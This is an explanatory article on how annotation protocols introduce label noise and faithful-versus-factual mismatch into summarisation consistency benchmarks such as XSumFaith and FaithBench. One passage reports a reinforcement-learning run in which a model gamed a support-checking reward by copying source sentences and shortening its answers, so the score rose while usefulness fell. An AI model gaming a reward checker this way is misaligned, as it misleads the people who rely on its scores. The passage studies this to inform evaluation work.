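# Label noise from annotation protocols in factual-consistency benchmarks for summarisation

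## Faithfulness, factuality and how a benchmark gets its labels

A factual-consistency benchmark is a collection of machine-written summaries that people have compared with the source documents. Each summary, or each sentence in it, is labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. Researchers use the labels to test metrics, which are automatic methods that take a source and a summary and return a score or a verdict. They judge a metric by how well it agrees with the labels, so mistakes in the labels affect every comparison of metrics that uses them. Some mistakes are slips by individual annotators, but others follow from the annotation protocol, the set of rules for turning human judgments into labels: the question the annotators answer, the items they see, the evidence they may use, the unit they judge and the way their votes are combined.

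Such benchmarks exist because summarisation systems add things and get things wrong. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. More than 70% contained hallucinations, the field's word for content that the source does not support. Language models have improved a great deal since then but still hallucinate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, analyse 750 summaries by ten newer models, on articles that the dataset's makers picked because automatic detectors disagreed about them. By majority vote, annotators judged that 396 of the summaries contained an unwanted hallucination.

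### Supported is not the same as true

A summary sentence is *faithful* if the source supports all of its content, meaning that the source states it or a reader can infer it from the source. The sentence is *factual* if all of its content is true of the world. Neither property implies the other, as an invented news item shows:

> Eastmere council closed the town's Old Bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its piers. The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. Mayor Ana Ruiz expects repairs to take six months.

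Suppose the bridge opened in 1913, but the reporter swapped two digits of the year, and everything else in the article is correct. Suppose also that the bridge crosses the River Linn, which the article never mentions.

| Summary sentence | Supported by the source? | True of the world? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge because of cracks. | Yes | Yes | Faithful and factual |
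| The Old Bridge opened in 1931. | Yes | No | Faithful, not factual |
| The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn. | No | Yes | Factual, not faithful |
| Mayor Ana Ruiz found the cracks in the Old Bridge. | No | No | Neither |

An annotator can fill in the "supported" column from the article alone, but the "true" column requires outside knowledge, meaning facts that are not in the article and that a reader may need to verify a sentence. The mistake in the 1931 sentence is especially hard to catch because nothing in the article reveals it, and an annotator would have to look up something the article appears to settle.

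Maynez and colleagues classify unsupported content by where it comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, such as by saying that the mayor found the cracks. The bridge article mentions the mayor, the engineers and the cracks, but the mayor did not find the cracks. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, such as the River Linn. Content of either type may be true or false. A sentence that put the bridge over the Thames would also be extrinsic, but false.

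Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" in a summary is correct, but the article does not state the connection. Most readers would make it without noticing and call the phrase supported, so inference is hard to separate from background knowledge. Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations can also be hard to tell apart. One system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" where the article had Zac Goldsmith. Maynez and colleagues count "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name does not appear in the article, although it also misrepresents Zac Goldsmith, who does appear there.

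Benchmarks usually call agreement with the source *factual consistency*, though the word "factual" can be confusing. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, distinguish fact checking, which compares a claim with all available knowledge, from consistency checking, which compares it with one document, "without guarantee that the information is true". Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary with correct added background "accurate but inconsistent", which describes the river sentence exactly. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, also judge consistency against the source alone, arguing that truth about the world depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever is judging. In the same passage, they say they use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably.

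A separate dispute concerns what a good summary should do. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary, and they note that the field has reached no consensus.

### Three families of metric

Entailment metrics use a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Laban and colleagues run such a model on every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. The simpler of their two versions takes the best score for each summary sentence and averages those scores.

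Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and compare those answers with the summary's. For the mayor sentence, the question might be "Who found the cracks?" The summary's answer is the mayor, but the article's is engineers, so the score falls.

Language models used as judges are given both texts and prompted for a verdict. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, find that these judges commonly correlate best with human judgment. But when Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, corrupted correct answers to questions in graded steps, a pipeline that splits an answer into separate claims tracked the corruption better than language-model judges did.

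In their standard form, all these methods compare the summary only with the source. A perfect method would accept the 1931 sentence and reject the river sentence. A language model might judge them differently if knowledge from its training affects its judgement.

### How judgments become labels

Benchmark makers first collect summaries by choosing a set of articles and running several summarisation systems on each one. They use several systems per article partly to save labour, since an annotator who has read an article can judge many summaries of it. For the dataset that later benchmarks call XSumFaith, Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles with five summaries each, four by machines and one by the journalist.

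Annotators then answer a question, which varies by protocol even though the task has the same name. Some protocols show one summary sentence at a time and ask whether it is consistent, yes or no. Others ask for a consistency rating from 1 to 5, or have annotators highlight the inconsistent words. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the dataset behind the 750 hard summaries, uses highlighting. Its instructions include the warning 'Do not confuse "faithful" with "factual"', apparently because annotators were expected to confuse them.

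Three people commonly judge each item, and a rule such as majority or unanimity combines their votes into a label. For one dataset with ratings from 1 to 5, Honovich and colleagues counted a summary as consistent only if every expert annotator gave it a 5.

When annotators judge sentences one by one, a further rule is needed to combine the sentence labels into a label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, call the standard rule conjunctive, meaning that the summary's label is the minimum of its sentences' labels. If supported sentences are labelled 1 and unsupported ones 0, a summary made of all four bridge sentences has the labels 1, 1, 0, 0. The minimum is 0, so the summary is unfaithful. A summary of twenty sentences with only one unsupported sentence would also be unfaithful.

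The result is a binary label for each item. Benchmarks that merge several datasets, such as *SummaC* and *TRUE*, convert the labels again so that those from different protocols share one format.

### Scoring a metric against the labels

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, misleads when one label dominates. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues merged, the share of consistent summaries runs from about 6% to 91%. At the top of that range, a "metric" that accepted everything would be right 91% of the time. They therefore use balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of positive items and the share of negative items that a metric classifies correctly:

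$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

With "supported" as the positive label, TP counts the supported items the metric accepts, and FN counts the supported items it rejects. TN counts the unsupported items it rejects, and FP counts the unsupported items it accepts.

In a small example, eight sentences are labelled "supported" and two "unsupported". A metric gives the supported sentences scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.62 and 0.41, and the unsupported ones 0.71 and 0.45. If it accepts every sentence that scores at least 0.5, it accepts seven of the eight supported sentences (87.5%) and rejects one of the two unsupported ones (50%). Its balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, 68.75%, and its plain accuracy is 80%. Accepting all ten sentences would also give a plain accuracy of 80%, but a balanced accuracy of only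 50%, the same as guessing.

A lot rides on the two unsupported sentences. Each is worth 25 points of balanced accuracy, while each supported sentence is worth 6.25.

Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. At 0.73, the same metric accepts six of the supported sentences and rejects both unsupported ones, which raises its balanced accuracy to 87.5%. Laban and colleagues pick a threshold for each dataset using separate validation data. In their worked example, a summary's three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the metric would accept that summary, although the conjunctive rule rejects it because of its third sentence.

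*TRUE* avoids choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of positive items the metric accepts against the share of negative items it accepts. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten sentences form 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs, and the supported sentence scores higher in 13 of them, so the area is 13/16, or about 0.81.

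### Wrong labels and misread labels

*Label noise* is a difference between the recorded label and the one that the protocol's definition would give if applied correctly. For example, an annotator who grew up in Eastmere might mark the river sentence as supported because she knows the river, even though the article doesn't support it.

Now suppose she correctly marks the sentence as unsupported, but a developer using the data takes "unsupported" to mean "false". This is *target mismatch*, in which the labels correctly record one property but people read them as another. A reader could make the opposite mistake with the 1931 sentence and take "supported" to mean "true".

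Label noise and target mismatch need largely different remedies. More annotators, better training or a second pass can reduce label noise, but they don't fix target mismatch, because even annotators who made no mistakes would call the 1931 sentence faithful. Asking annotators a different question, or naming more carefully what their answers measure, helps with target mismatch. It can be hard to tell which problem a dataset has if its protocol doesn't define "consistent", because there is then no correct application of the protocol to compare the labels with.

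Zhang and colleagues give a clear case of label noise. In one group of datasets they picked out summaries that carried the human label "faithful" but in which five language models all flagged the same sentence or sentences as unsupported. An annotator rechecked 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed 22 as unfaithful. Under the conjunctive rule, one such sentence is enough to make the summary's label wrong. (They went looking for suspicious cases, so 22 in 28 is not an error rate for the data as a whole.)

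*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a prominent leaderboard, shows target mismatch in its choice of names. It tests whether a model's answer keeps to a given document, and defines this as factuality "with respect to given context". But it labels a passing answer "accurate" and calls the resulting number a "factuality score". An answer that repeated 1931 from the bridge article would count as accurate. Someone who sees the score without reading the paper may well not know that it measures faithfulness to the document.

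The choice of target also changes how good a metric looks. Maynez and colleagues found that one entailment metric had a correlation of 0.43 with human labels for faithfulness and 0.26 with those for factuality.

### What depends on the labels

People use human labels to choose metrics for evaluating language models. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each of three judge models on 402 human-labelled responses and kept the prompt that agreed best with the labels. For the next version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared candidate judges on 320 responses, ranked them by macro-F1, another score that gives both classes equal weight, and selected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 65.18, and the best rejected candidate scored 64.87. Only about a fifth of the 320 responses had the negative label, so relabelling a single response can move GPT-5's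 score by about half a point, which could have changed the choice of judge.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-based AI systems, uses its own small detector to rank more than 130 language models by how often they hallucinate. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, report that the detector's balanced accuracy on whole summaries is 65.8%, averaged over four datasets with human labels. This modest score could reflect errors by the detector or errors in the labels, so interpreting it requires checking the labels.

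Researchers also use metrics to train models. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) score pairs of summaries with two metrics, one of them from *SummaC*. They keep the pairs in which both metrics give the same summary the higher score, and train a summariser to favour that summary.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies a more direct method, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the share of its sentences that a checker finds supported. The checker is a larger relative of the one that *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested on LLM-AggreFact, a merged benchmark. In one run, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, because the model learned to copy sentences from its sources. Faulty labels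 did not cause this, since a copied sentence is normally supported, but the run shows how strongly training favours whatever a checker accepts. The same would happen with a checker that looked good only because of faulty labels. Copying also carries over the source's own errors, so a reward for support alone gives the 1931 sentence full credit.

Even studies that criticise metrics tend to take the labels as given. *Verify with Caution* (2025), which examines how metrics fail, assumes that the human annotations in LLM-AggreFact are highly accurate and leave little room for ambiguity. It lists this assumption as a limitation and leaves testing it to future work.

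## When supported content is counted as correct without a check

XSumFaith contains human judgments of both faithfulness and factuality, which Maynez and colleagues collected in two stages. The first stage tested whether a summary was supported, and only summaries that failed it were checked for truth in the second. In the published results, summaries that passed the first stage count as factual without a truth check. The dataset dates from 2020, but people still use it. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, lists 1,250 XSumFaith items among its tests.

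### The two stages

Maynez and colleagues drew their 500 BBC articles at random from the test set of XSum, where the journalist's introductory sentence serves as the reference summary. Four systems, all far weaker than current models, generated the machine summaries. PTGEN is a recurrent network that can copy words from the article, and TCONVS2S is a convolutional network. TRANS2S and BERTS2S are transformers, but only BERTS2S started from a pretrained language model.

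In stage one, three annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They had trained in two pilot rounds and were instructed to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. They marked every span that the article did not support and classified it as intrinsic or extrinsic.

In stage two, three annotators judged whether a summary was factual. They had the article and could also consult Wikipedia or Google Search. A summary counted as factual if they found supporting evidence for everything in it, and as not factual if anything in it contradicted the article.

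Only 1,869 pairs reached this stage, because Maynez and colleagues left out the summaries they regarded as faithful and all the journalists' references. They called the references "presumably factual", although the stage-one annotators had agreed on unsupported content in 76.9% of them. The presumption is reasonable, since a journalist usually knows more about a story than the article contains, but nobody tested it.

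The bridge article from the previous section shows what this procedure does. It gives the opening year as 1931, and the true year is 1913. Suppose that one system repeats the wrong year and another somehow produces the right one:

| Summary sentence | Stage one | Stage two | Counted as factual? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge because of cracks. | Faithful | Skipped | Yes | Yes |
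| The Old Bridge opened in 1931. | Faithful | Skipped | Yes | No |
| The Old Bridge opened in 1913. | Hallucinated | Contradicts the article | No | Yes |
| The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn. | Hallucinated | True | Yes | Yes |
| Mayor Ana Ruiz found the cracks in the Old Bridge. | Hallucinated | False | No | No |

The two sentences about the opening year get swapped labels. Sending every summary to stage two would not reliably fix this, because an annotator could accept the article itself as evidence for 1931 and would still have to reject 1913 under the rule about contradictions.

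### Where the "factual" summaries come from

The main results table has a column headed "+Fact.", which gives the percentage of each system's summaries that are "faithful and/or factual". These are all the faithful summaries plus the unfaithful ones that all three stage-two annotators judged true.

| System | Faithful (%) | Unfaithful but judged true (%) | "+Fact." (%) | Share of "+Fact." due to faithfulness alone |
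|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 24.7 | 2.6 | 27.3 | 90% |
| TCONVS2S | 21.5 | 5.4 | 26.9 | 80% |
| TRANS2S | 20.7 | 4.6 | 25.3 | 82% |
| BERTS2S | 26.9 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 78% |

Across the four systems, about 82% of the summaries in the "+Fact." column are there because the article supports them. These were included without a vote on whether they were true, whereas unfaithful summaries were included only if three annotators voted that they were true.

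This affects how the systems compare. PTGEN ranks second in the "+Fact." column, but it has the smallest share of summaries that annotators judged true, at 2.6%. Its rank depends on its faithful summaries, and it is the system built to copy words from the article. If an article contained a false statement, copying it would have raised PTGEN's factuality score.

BERTS2S does best in both groups, so its first place does not depend on the rule. But the column does not show that 34.7% of BERTS2S's summaries are true, because annotators established the truth of only 7.8%. The other 26.9% were counted as correct because they agree with their articles.

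### Truth judgments that the column leaves out

The number of pairs in stage two looks odd given these percentages. Of the 2,000 machine summaries, 1,869 went to stage two because they were "marked with at least one intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination", which leaves 131 without a mark. Yet between 21% and 27% of each system's summaries count as faithful, or about 470 in total.

The explanation seems to be that Maynez and colleagues used two thresholds. For the percentages, a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words. For entry to stage two, a mark from a single annotator was apparently enough. On this reading the machine summaries divide as follows:

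- About 1,530 had at least one word that all three annotators marked. They count as unfaithful and went to stage two.
- About 340 had some marks but no word that all three marked. They count as faithful and went to stage two as well.
- The remaining 131 had no marks. They count as faithful and skipped stage two.

This is an inference from the published totals, as the paper does not describe the middle group, but the released data support it. According to the *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, the file of truth judgments has 5,597 rows, one for each annotator's verdict on a summary. Three verdicts on each of 1,869 summaries would make 5,607 rows, almost the same number, while three on each of only the 1,530 unfaithful summaries would make about 4,600.

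Annotators probably did judge the truth of about 340 "faithful" summaries, but the "+Fact." column counts all of them as factual, however they were judged. On average, the column classes 28.6% of machine summaries as factual. If none of the 340 had received three votes for being true, that figure would be under 12%. The actual figure must be between the two, probably well above the minimum, because content that only one or two annotators found unsupported is likelier to be true than content that all three rejected. It could be counted from the annotation files.

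Losing these verdicts is unfortunate because annotators agreed more on truth than on hallucinations. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.88 and 0.91 for truth on the four systems and between 0.67 and 0.73 for hallucinations.

### Four conditions for the shortcut

If everything in a source is true and the source supports a sentence, the sentence is true. Treating faithful summaries as factual is therefore a legitimate shortcut if the source is true, is still current when someone reads the summary, and does not contradict itself or the other sources in use. The stage-one annotators must also have been right that the source supports the summary.

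#### The source is true

How often sources are wrong is hard to measure because checking them requires a better source. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions instead. They drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a language-model system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of these conflicts, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%).

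That figure is a lower bound on contradictions, because the system can miss some. It is not quite an error rate, because the sampled statement may be the correct one in a conflicting pair, and an error that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts is not counted. XSum's articles come from the BBC, not Wikipedia, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of them contain mistakes. But it is relevant to stage two, where annotators could use Wikipedia to decide what was true.

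Mistakes like the one about the bridge are common among the contradictions. In a larger collection that Semnani and colleagues built, 54.7% of the contradictions were discrepancies between numbers, and many of those involved dates. They also give an example from an older dataset. François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia gives 1492 as the year the title was created. A summary that repeated this wrong date would still be faithful to the table.

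Summarisation systems do pass such errors on. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial systems that listen to medical appointments and write clinical notes. Three medical students acted out appointments between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, with an interpreter who made 20 scripted mistakes. One system carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. In one scene, the Spanish speaker said that a child's throat itched, the interpreter said it was burning, and both notes recorded a burning throat.

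A metric that compared those notes with the interpreter's English would score "burning" as fully supported. If the source is the whole recording, it is less clear whether "burning" is supported, because the recording also contains the correct Spanish. One system sometimes recovered the Spanish original, for example when the interpreter left out that a patient wheezed. The study is small, and a few of its cases are borderline. Under a stricter definition, the counts fall to 9 and 11.

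#### The source is current

The bridge article also says that the bridge "carries 9,000 vehicles a day". A summary that repeated this would be faithful but false, because the bridge has carried no vehicles since Monday. When the repairs are finished six months later, the sentence will be true again and "Eastmere's Old Bridge is closed" will be false, although the article supports both sentences throughout.

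One XSum article used by Maynez and colleagues covers the run-up to the 2016 London mayoral election and refers to "current mayor Boris Johnson". A summary that called Johnson the mayor would still have been faithful to the article in 2020, four years after he left office. Maynez and colleagues describe no rule for the date on which a summary must be true, so annotators who checked such a claim on Wikipedia would have had to choose a date themselves.

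Retracted research is a more serious version of the problem, because a paper's text may stay the same after its journal retracts it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three language models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases. A faithful summary of one of these articles would pass any check against the article, and a language-model judge without a search tool would be unlikely to flag it.

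#### The sources agree

A source that contradicts itself, whether it is a single document or a whole collection, supports sentences that cannot all be true. FEVEROUS is a fact-verification dataset in which annotators label claims by finding evidence for or against them in Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that other evidence in Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled "Supports". Annotators could have labelled these claims "Refutes" if they had come across a different page first.

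#### Stage one was right

The last condition can fail even if the source is perfect. An XSum article reports that police stopped a 15-year-old who was driving a tractor "as a taxi for his drunk mates". One system's summary says the boy was "driving a taxi on a night taxi". *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum et al., 2024) gives this as an example of a wrong label. Most of the original annotators had judged the summary consistent, and experts later overruled them. If most of the annotators found nothing wrong, no word can have received three marks. Although the boy was driving a tractor, the summary therefore counts as faithful under the stricter rule too, and so as factual.

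Readers can form false beliefs even from a summary that was correctly judged to be supported. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied 1,600 summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles, and annotators found problems in 30.3% of them. In at most 5% of the summaries, the copied text took on a new meaning that the article did not support. For example, one summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", when the climbers had died trying to reach the top of Everest. The other problems were in text that the article did entail, such as a "he" with no clear referent or a selection of facts that left the wrong impression. Most of these problems arise between sentences, so they should be rarer in the one-sentence summaries of XSumFaith.

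### The same assumption in other benchmarks

XSumFaith is unusual in that the assumption affects a published number. Elsewhere it tends to appear in a definition or an instruction.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriGray, a benchmark with a separate label for sentences that do not follow from the document alone but do follow from the document and world knowledge together. Its definitions assume that the document and world knowledge do not contradict each other. This assumption is necessary because, in standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the premises include both 1931 and 1913 as the year the bridge opened, then "Eastmere has a zoo" follows from them as well, and no sentence could count as fabricated. Ding and colleagues also removed documents that contradict themselves, which would cause the same problem.

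Nahum and colleagues wrote the assumption that the source is true into their instructions. When they asked crowd workers to relabel statements, they described the grounding, meaning the text to compare a statement with, as "A factual text". One of their prompts for language models includes the sentence "TEXT 1 is a fact." This is sensible for collecting faithfulness labels, because it tells annotators not to dispute the source. An annotator from Eastmere who knows that the bridge opened in 1913 would still correctly mark the 1931 sentence as consistent. But it would be a mistake to later read "factually consistent" as a finding that the statement is true, because the annotators were told to assume that the source was true.

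The assumption is hardest to defend when there are several sources, especially when researchers have chosen them because they differ. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, built DiverseSumm, a dataset of 245 news stories with ten articles each. For each story, they looked for questions that many of the articles answer, but not all in the same way. They asked language models to summarise the differences and had people check each summary sentence for faithfulness. Annotators' instructions were to accept a sentence if "at least one article" supports it.

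Suppose seven of ten articles give 1931 as the bridge's opening year and three give 1913. Under this rule, "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1913" are both faithful, and a summary could contain both and get full marks. The two sentences contradict each other, so a reader can tell without outside knowledge that at least one of them is false.

Taken literally, the rule also excludes a sentence that a good summary should contain, such as "Reports disagree on whether the bridge opened in 1913 or 1931." No single article supports that sentence unless one discusses the disagreement. The annotators probably did not apply the rule so strictly, because they accepted 95.6% of GPT-4's sentences and 98.4% of GPT-3.5's, and both models had been instructed to describe how the articles differ.

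Many of the differences between articles in Huang and colleagues' DiverseSumm are matters of opinion or prediction. If one article quotes an economist who expects a recession and another quotes one who doesn't, a summary can report both views without saying anything false. The any-article rule works well for sentences that name whose view they report but badly for plain statements of fact, and the label doesn't distinguish the two.

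The rule also treats unreliable articles the same as reliable ones, and models have trouble distinguishing the two. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models write summaries from two texts, one from a reputable source such as *Encyclopedia Britannica* and one from Reddit, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. According to a grading model, the Reddit text still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries, depending on the model and the reputable source. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3, are no longer current. If annotators applied the any-article rule to these summaries, they would label every claim taken from Reddit as faithful.

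### Why this favours metrics that only check support

A metric that reproduced the stage-one labels of XSumFaith exactly, without using any knowledge of the world, would accept about 82% of the summaries labelled "factual" under "+Fact." and reject every "non-factual" one. It would appear to be very good at recognising truth. A metric that looked up each claim would reject the 1931 sentence because the year is wrong, but this would count as a mistake under the label. A developer who wanted to catch false statements could easily pick the wrong metric by relying on this label.

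The correlations that Maynez and colleagues reported are consistent with metrics that track truth only by way of support. These are results for methods from 2020, so they matter as history rather than as a guide to current metrics:

| Metric | Correlation with faithful | Correlation with factual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap with the reference) | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
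| BERTScore (similarity to the reference) | 0.190 | 0.116 | 0.61 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.61 |

The metrics differ a lot in quality, but each loses a little under 40% of its correlation when the target changes from faithful to factual. If a metric carries no information about truth except through support, then its two correlations should be related by

$$r(\text{metric}, \text{factual}) = r(\text{metric}, \text{faithful}) \times r(\text{faithful}, \text{factual})$$

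The last factor is the same for every metric, so all of them should shrink by the same proportion. That is roughly what happened.

If "factual" in this table meant the label behind the "+Fact." column, the last factor would be about 0.88, because that label contains all the faithful summaries and few others. The entailment metric would then have scored about 0.38. The reported 0.264 is much lower, which suggests that Maynez and colleagues, who don't specify which truth judgments they used, calculated it from a different version, perhaps the stage-two verdicts alone. If that guess is right, the gap between 0.264 and 0.38 roughly shows how much the metric would have gained from a factual label that includes every faithful summary.

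### When faithfulness is the right target

One objection is that a summary should report what its source says. If the bridge article gives 1931, a summary that gives 1913 has misreported the article, even if 1913 is correct. A reader might want the summary to find out what the article claims, or to decide whether to trust it. A system that silently corrected its sources would also be hard to check, since nobody could tell its corrections from its hallucinations. Annotators can judge faithfulness by comparing the summary with its source, but establishing whether a news item is true may take hours or be impossible.

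This is a good argument for collecting faithfulness labels, and it shows that the question used in stage one of XSumFaith was sensible. *Thomson* uses the dataset in the same way, with the model judging whether the article directly supports the summary, regardless of whether the summary is true. The 1931 sentence has the right label for that question.

The argument doesn't work for the "+Fact." column, which adds some summaries to the faithful ones because they are true. Maynez and colleagues asked the stage-two annotators whether a summary was true or false, and they describe the hallucinations that failed as "erroneous". Most readers would also take "factual" to mean true. A sentence that repeats the document's mistake might still count as factual under the paper's definition, which accepts hallucinations that are "factual with respect to the document and the associated background knowledge".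 But a name such as "supported by the article or judged true", though clumsy, would describe what the column contains.

Faithfulness is also not enough for some uses. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) collected doctors' opinions on summaries of medical research, some written by people and some by language models. The specialists did not want a summary to repeat "wrong information" if "the source was wrong". They also objected to drug doses that had appeared in trials but that regulators had not approved. A summary could report such a dose accurately, and a doctor might then act on it without opening the paper.

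## When true statements missing from the source are counted as errors

If annotators may use only the article as evidence, they label "The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn" unsupported when the article doesn't say so, even though the sentence is true. Summaries often add true facts like this, especially when people write them, so a benchmark's results can depend heavily on how these additions are labelled.

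### Why summaries contain facts that their sources lack

In XSum, the reference summary is the journalist's introduction, and the source is the rest of the article. News writers usually introduce people in full and shorten their names later. If the introduction has "President Obama" and the rest has only "Obama", the title is missing from the source. Annotators who check the summary only against the source then mark "President" as unsupported, even though it is correct. Maynez and colleagues expected this and noted that the introductions often contain true information that is missing from the rest of the article.

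Models trained on such pairs learn to do the same. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article about asylum policy that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The summariser BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct but do not appear in the article.

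Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, needed reference summaries whose content a reader could infer solely from the document. They checked the references for 500 XSum articles and 100 articles from CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail news, and edited those that failed. Roughly 90% of the XSum references and 30% of the CNN/DM references needed editing, usually because they contained information that was true but not in the document.

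*MiRANews* (2021) pairs each news article in its dataset with "assisting" articles that also bear on the summary. A hand count in 30 human-written summaries found 22 claims that the main article did not support. Ten of these were true as general knowledge and eleven were correct according to an assisting article, so only one was an error. A source-only protocol would count all 22 as hallucinations.

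*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) lists hallucination among the weaknesses of human references. In one of its examples, an article describes two incidents "within several months", and the human summary changes this to "three months". The paper calls this incorrect. But three months could well be the right figure, and a journalist might have known it. The article alone can't show whether the figure is right, so the example establishes only that the summary is unfaithful to the article.

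### One sentence, several labels

Tam and colleagues label every summary either consistent or inconsistent, and a summary that adds true information missing from the document counts as inconsistent. In one of their examples, a woman falls from Peveril Point. Replacing "Peveril Point" with "a cliff" would make the summary inconsistent because the article doesn't say that Peveril Point is a cliff, even though it is.

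Other datasets put true additions in a separate class. For *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) had two annotators mark spans in 600 summaries by the summarisers BART and PEGASUS. The annotators labelled content "world knowledge" if it was missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. In a summary about "Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", "Wayne" was world knowledge and "Manchester City" was an error. Cao and Wang argue that evaluations should not treat world knowledge as extrinsic hallucination.

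Cao and colleagues labelled named entities, numbers and dates instead of free spans. They extracted 2,838 of them from 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and checked whether those the article did not support were true. The article supported 67.7% of the total. Another 15.5% were "factual hallucinations" such as Juncker's title, 14.8% were "non-factual hallucinations", and 1.9% misrepresented something in the article. So almost half of the unsupported entities were true.

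Cao and colleagues' result seems to clash with that of Maynez and colleagues, who found over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations to be erroneous. The summarisers may partly explain the difference, since BART was stronger than the systems Maynez and colleagues tested. The unit of judgment probably matters too. Cao and colleagues labelled each entity separately, whereas Maynez and colleagues judged the truth of whole summaries, so one invented name made a summary false however many correct titles it contained.

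*FaithBench* divides clear hallucinations into "unwanted" and "benign". A benign hallucination is one that a reader would accept or even welcome, because general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. A third class, "questionable", covers content whose classification may depend on who is asked. The definition of "benign" is awkward because content that follows logically from the passage is not a hallucination under most definitions, and because readers differ in which additions they welcome.

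| Protocol | Label for "The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn" |
|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Factually inconsistent |
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination, then factual in the second stage |
| Cao and Wang | World knowledge, if Wikipedia confirms it |
| Cao and colleagues | Factual hallucination (for "River Linn") |
| *FaithBench* | Benign, if a reader would accept it |

These differences cause problems when labels are made binary, as metrics usually require. When *FaithBench* scores detectors, it counts unwanted and questionable content as hallucinated, but not benign content. A detector that accepts the river sentence would therefore be right on *FaithBench* but wrong under Tam and colleagues' rule.

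The choice also affects the ranking of summarisers. In *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations are counted, with 49% of its summaries affected. If benign ones count too, the figure rises to 84% and the model falls to joint seventh. The exact ranks mean little, because each model contributed fewer than 70 summaries, all of them of deliberately difficult articles, but a rise of 35 percentage points is still large for a change of definition.

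#### Which of these judgments can people reproduce?

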